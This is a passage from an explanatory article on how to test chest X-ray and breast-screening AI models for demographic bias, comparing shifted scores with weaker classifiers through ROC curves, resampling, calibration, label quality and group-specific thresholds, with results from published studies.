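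In groups where the models wrongly cleared a larger share of sick patients, they generally flagged a smaller share of healthy patients by mistake. Seyyed-Kalantari and her colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must have been selectively underdiagnosing these groups. This pattern suggests that the "no finding" score was shifted upward for them.

The researchers also calculated how often cleared patients were actually sick. This rate was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger people than for older ones. Sick young patients were more likely to be cleared than sick older ones, but a clear result was still more reliable for young patients because a smaller share of them were sick.

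### One ROC curve or two

Either a shifted score or a weaker classifier can produce a higher false positive rate. Suppose the "no finding" scores of sick and healthy patients each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and all groups share a threshold of 0.84. In group A, sick patients average 0 and healthy patients 1.6. In group B, all scores are 0.5 higher than in group A. In group C, only the sick patients' scores are 0.5 higher, so they overlap more with those of healthy patients.

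| Result | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients cleared (false positive rate) | 20% | 37% | 37% |
| Healthy patients cleared (true positive rate) | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Healthy patients cleared, after a new threshold limits the false positive rate to 20% | 78% | 78% | 60% |

The underdiagnosis rate is the same in groups B and C. Raising the threshold by 0.5 gives group B the same results as group A, but in group C the model then clears only 60% of healthy patients. A plot distinguishes the two cases:

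1. Draw a separate ROC curve for each group.
2. Mark the point on each curve that corresponds to the shared threshold.
3. If the curves coincide but the points differ, the scores have shifted. If one curve lies below the other, the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in that group. Both faults can occur together.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues made this comparison for race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and chose thresholds that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. They examined "no finding" and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For pleural effusion, a positive is a sick patient, so a low true positive rate means missed disease.

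| Label and collection | Patients | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | White | 0.87 | 79% | 20% |
| No finding, CheXpert | Black | 0.88 | 84% | 23% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.85 | 75% | 19% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | Black | 0.85 | 80% | 25% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | White | 0.86 | 77% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Black | 0.86 | 71% | 16% |
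| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.89 | 84% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Black | 0.91 | 79% | 15% |

The AUC for Black patients is at least as high as for white patients in all four comparisons, and both rates always differ in the same direction. The ROC curves also have similar shapes. Glocker and colleagues conclude that most of the differences mean only that the models perform differently across groups, not that they perform worse for some. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the "no finding" scores in MIMIC-CXR are about 0.2 standard deviations higher for Black patients, whether sick or healthy. This small shift is enough for the model to label 25% of sick Black patients "no finding", compared with 19% of sick white patients.

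They summarised performance at the threshold with Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) and found it fairly similar across groups. But J changes along a single ROC curve, so it cannot replace the ROC plot. In the example above, J is 0.58 for group A and 0.53 for group B, although their curves are identical.

### Resampling the test set

A shift can come from the model or from differences between the patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker had already raised the second possibility as an objection to the 2021 study, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022). In CheXpert, 7% of X-rays from white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 9% of those from Black women over 40. For women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%. Black patients in the collection were also several years younger on average. Mukherjee, Shen and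 colleagues raised confounding too, in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022).

Researchers can test how much these differences matter by resampling. Suppose a model wrongly clears 40% of sick patients under 40 and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. If 20% of the sick white patients and 50% of the sick Black patients are under 40, it clears 16% of the sick white patients and 25% of the sick Black patients. To match the ages, researchers draw a new test set with replacement from the sick Black patients, giving each patient under 40 a relative weight of 0.4 (20% / 50%) and each older patient a weight of 1.6 (80% / 50%). The model wrongly clears 16% of the new set, the same as for white patients.

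Glocker and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers from each racial group and controlled for age and disease prevalence.

| Label and collection | Patients | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | White | 0.87 | 80% | 20% |
| No finding, CheXpert | Black | 0.89 | 81% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.84 | 74% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | Black | 0.86 | 77% | 21% |
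| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | White | 0.87 | 78% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Black | 0.85 | 72% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.89 | 85% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Black | 0.90 | 80% | 16% |

The gap in false positive rates for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. Most of the gap for pleural effusion remained. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Their CheXpert results offer some support for this, since the AUC for Black patients is 0.02 lower. But in MIMIC-CXR it is slightly higher, so the problem there looks like a downward shift in scores.

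Changing the proportions of positives and negatives cannot by itself change either error rate, so resampling must have worked by changing which patients were in each set. Age is one likely reason this mattered, and the mix of diseases may be another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that wrongly cleared patients were less likely than other sick patients to have pleural effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. In MIMIC-CXR, about 38% of white patients' X-rays with a finding showed effusion, compared with 27% of Black patients'. Black patients' diseases may therefore have been harder to see on average.

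The researchers also applied each model to the other hospital's X-rays. The models trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both had a false positive rate of 23% for Black patients in CheXpert. This suggests that the gap comes from the test patients and not from a peculiarity of one training set. But more than three quarters of the images in each collection were of white patients, so the two models could have learned the same bias.

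Resampling can also make estimates look much more precise than they are, because drawing the same patients repeatedly adds no information about their group. For Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, the published 95% interval for the "no finding" true positive rate narrows from 71–77% to 73–74% after resampling, although the test set still contains only 562 Asian patients.

A gap can still harm patients after it has been explained. If the model misses more disease in young people, and a larger share of the Black patients are young, a larger share of sick Black patients will go home without treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs. Glocker and colleagues agree that a higher false positive rate for "no finding" has important clinical implications.

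### Calibration and the quality of the labels

The next step is to check calibration by dividing the images into narrow score bands and comparing the groups' shares of healthy patients in each band. If the shares match, higher scores in one group may simply reflect better health, much as with the criminal risk scores. If one group's shares are lower, its scores are too high.

Glocker and colleagues' figures allow a crude version of this check with two score bands, above and below the threshold. In MIMIC-CXR, 64% of the X-rays the model cleared for Black patients were labelled "no finding", compared with 61% for white patients. Among the X-rays it did not clear, the figures were 13% and 11%. They give no sign that the "no finding" scores are too high for Black patients relative to the recorded labels, even though the model clears a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick white patients.

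The recorded labels may be wrong. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" labels in CheXpert agreed only moderately with labels assigned by radiologists, with an F1 score of 0.76 (this combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found). If doctors also missed more disease in some groups, the model would have learned from their mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a random split puts the same mistakes into the training and test data, so a test could make a biased model look fair or a fair model look biased, as with the mislabelled tweets in African American English.

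This objection applies to the 2021 study's conclusion, but it also limits how far resampling can reassure us, because matching patients by age and recorded disease does not correct errors in the records. Bernhardt and colleagues say that relabelling is the most effective, and perhaps the only, remedy for systematic underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that their labels were not free of bias and that the software might be less accurate for some groups.

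### Separate thresholds and recalibration

If the two groups' ROC curves coincide, Hardt and his co-authors' method can correct a shift without retraining the model, by setting a separate threshold for each group so that both are at the same point on the curve.

When the curves do not meet at a useful point, the method has to make some decisions at random. In the example above, group C's curve lies below group A's, so at a false positive rate of 20% the model clears 60% of the healthy patients in group C and 78% in group A. One way to equalise these rates is to ignore the X-rays of about 30% of group A's patients and clear one in five of those patients at random. This makes the results worse for group A without improving them for group C. Better images, more accurate labels or more training data from group C would be more useful, but which of these would help depends on why the model is poor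 at telling that group's healthy and sick patients apart.

Recalibration instead adjusts each group's scores to match the observed probabilities, then uses one threshold for everyone. It does not necessarily equalise error rates. Suppose two groups are the same size, but 10% of the first and 30% of the second are sick. In both groups, a certain pattern appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model that isn't given the patient's group assigns everyone with the pattern a 50% probability of disease. If the hospital counts scores of 50% or higher as positive, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 20%. For patients with the pattern, the true probabilities are 31% in the first group and 63% in the second, so recalibration would move the first group below the threshold and the model would miss every sick patient in that group.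 The hospital would then need to decide whether a 31% risk is high enough to follow up.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to group thresholds for several reasons. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately, and combining race, sex, age and insurance multiplies the number of thresholds. Racial categories are partly social, and people with similar backgrounds may describe themselves differently. Equalising only the false positive rate is easy but can create large gaps in the false negative rate. Any of these corrections also requires the hospital to know each patient's group.

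Separate thresholds for each group also raise legal objections, since two patients with the same score could receive different care because of their race or sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. That ban does not cover medicine, but Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health care, and a hospital that used racial thresholds would probably have to justify them. The ethical arguments are more mixed, because a common threshold can leave more disease undetected in one group. Age-based thresholds may be easier to defend, because doctors already consider age when they interpret many tests.

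Some models need their threshold changed for all patients. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied rare findings on chest X-rays and changed the threshold for each finding, but not the scores. They chose thresholds that detected as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping a minimum share of alerts correct. In VinDr-CXR, another public collection, the new thresholds reduced the share of rare findings missed from 47% to 27%, and from 63% to 13% in the worst-served age group. Alerts for these findings rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays. The test set had only 56 positives for rare findings, and most patients' ages were missing.

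In the much larger MIMIC-CXR test set, the same approach tripled the alerts but still missed 74% of rare findings overall and 88% in the racial group with the highest miss rate. Many positives evidently scored below many negatives, so lowering the threshold further would produce more false alarms.

### When equal performance is the wrong test

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined models that make the best possible predictions from the information available, under different assumptions about how groups differ. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of their settings.

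The expected result depends on why the groups differ. If they differ in characteristics such as age, but those characteristics predict disease equally well in each group, the best model is calibrated in every group but can have unequal error rates. If a disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs, a model without access to group membership has equal error rates but is miscalibrated within groups, as in the X-ray pattern example. If the same disease looks different across groups, neither calibration nor equal error rates is guaranteed, and giving the model information about the group can improve its predictions.

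X-ray models complicate these distinctions because they may be able to infer a patient's group from the image. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models contain significant information about patients' age, race and sex. Glocker and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models use that information. They predicted race from X-rays about as well with the internal features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as with those of a disease model.

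Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each group with a weighted version of the whole population. To control for age, an evaluator gives extra weight to people whose ages are typical of the group, then subtracts the model's performance on the weighted population from its performance on the group. In the resampling example, weighting the population so that half of the sick patients are under 40 would give a false positive rate of 25%, the same as for Black patients. The difference would be zero, so age would account for the whole gap.

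A result of zero does not show that the model is good. It might miss disease in young people because its training data included too few of them, and controlling for age would hide this failure. Glocker and colleagues' resampling has the same limitation. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't separate such avoidable errors from those that even the best model would make.

Selection can undermine the comparison. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients admitted to intensive care, which excludes about 100,000 X-rays. If doctors sent equally ill Black and white patients to intensive care at different rates, results for the remaining patients might not apply to the hospital as a whole. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both the outcome and the group, even a model calibrated for every group in the data may be miscalibrated in the wider population.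 Correcting this from the selected data alone requires assumptions about how patients were selected.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and US census data, not on medical images. In the census data, people's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. A correction that works for one task can therefore fail for another, even with similar data.

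### Recent medical imaging studies

Newer X-ray models show the pattern that started the debate. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on both images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's false positive rates for "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Groups with higher false positive rates again tended to have lower false negative rates. This is consistent with a shifted score, but age groups also differ greatly in their diseases.

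There is also some evidence of weaker classifiers. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) examined a general-purpose X-ray model that developers can adapt to particular diseases. In results published by the Radiological Society of North America, three versions of it did worse than a model trained directly on CheXpert, especially for women on "no finding" and for Black patients on pleural effusion. The comparison used Youden's J, so a shift in scores could account for part of the decline. The three versions also did much worse on an enlarged heart for all groups, which points to a more general weakness.

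Researchers still use measures that test for different things. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares each group's AUC with the overall AUC, which can detect poor separability but not a shift. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses both AUC gaps and the underdiagnosis rate at a shared threshold, which is more informative. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) defines bias as a difference in performance, on the grounds that there is no evidence that some groups' X-rays are harder to classify, although Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues expect difficulty to vary, for instance with age. That paper also measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on prevalence, so even random scores would produce a gap between groups if one group had more disease.

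In breast screening, researchers have compared AI with human readers on the same images, which largely avoids the problem that different groups have different mixes of cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reached a similar result, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Even with 300 cancers, an estimated detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

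Another breast-imaging algorithm, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, gave more false positives for Black women than for white women, and more for older women than for those aged 51 to 60, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics*. Without the detection rates for the same groups, one can't tell whether the algorithm's scores are shifted or it is less accurate on these women's images. Buyers often lack even the false positive rates for each group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan and found that none reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity.
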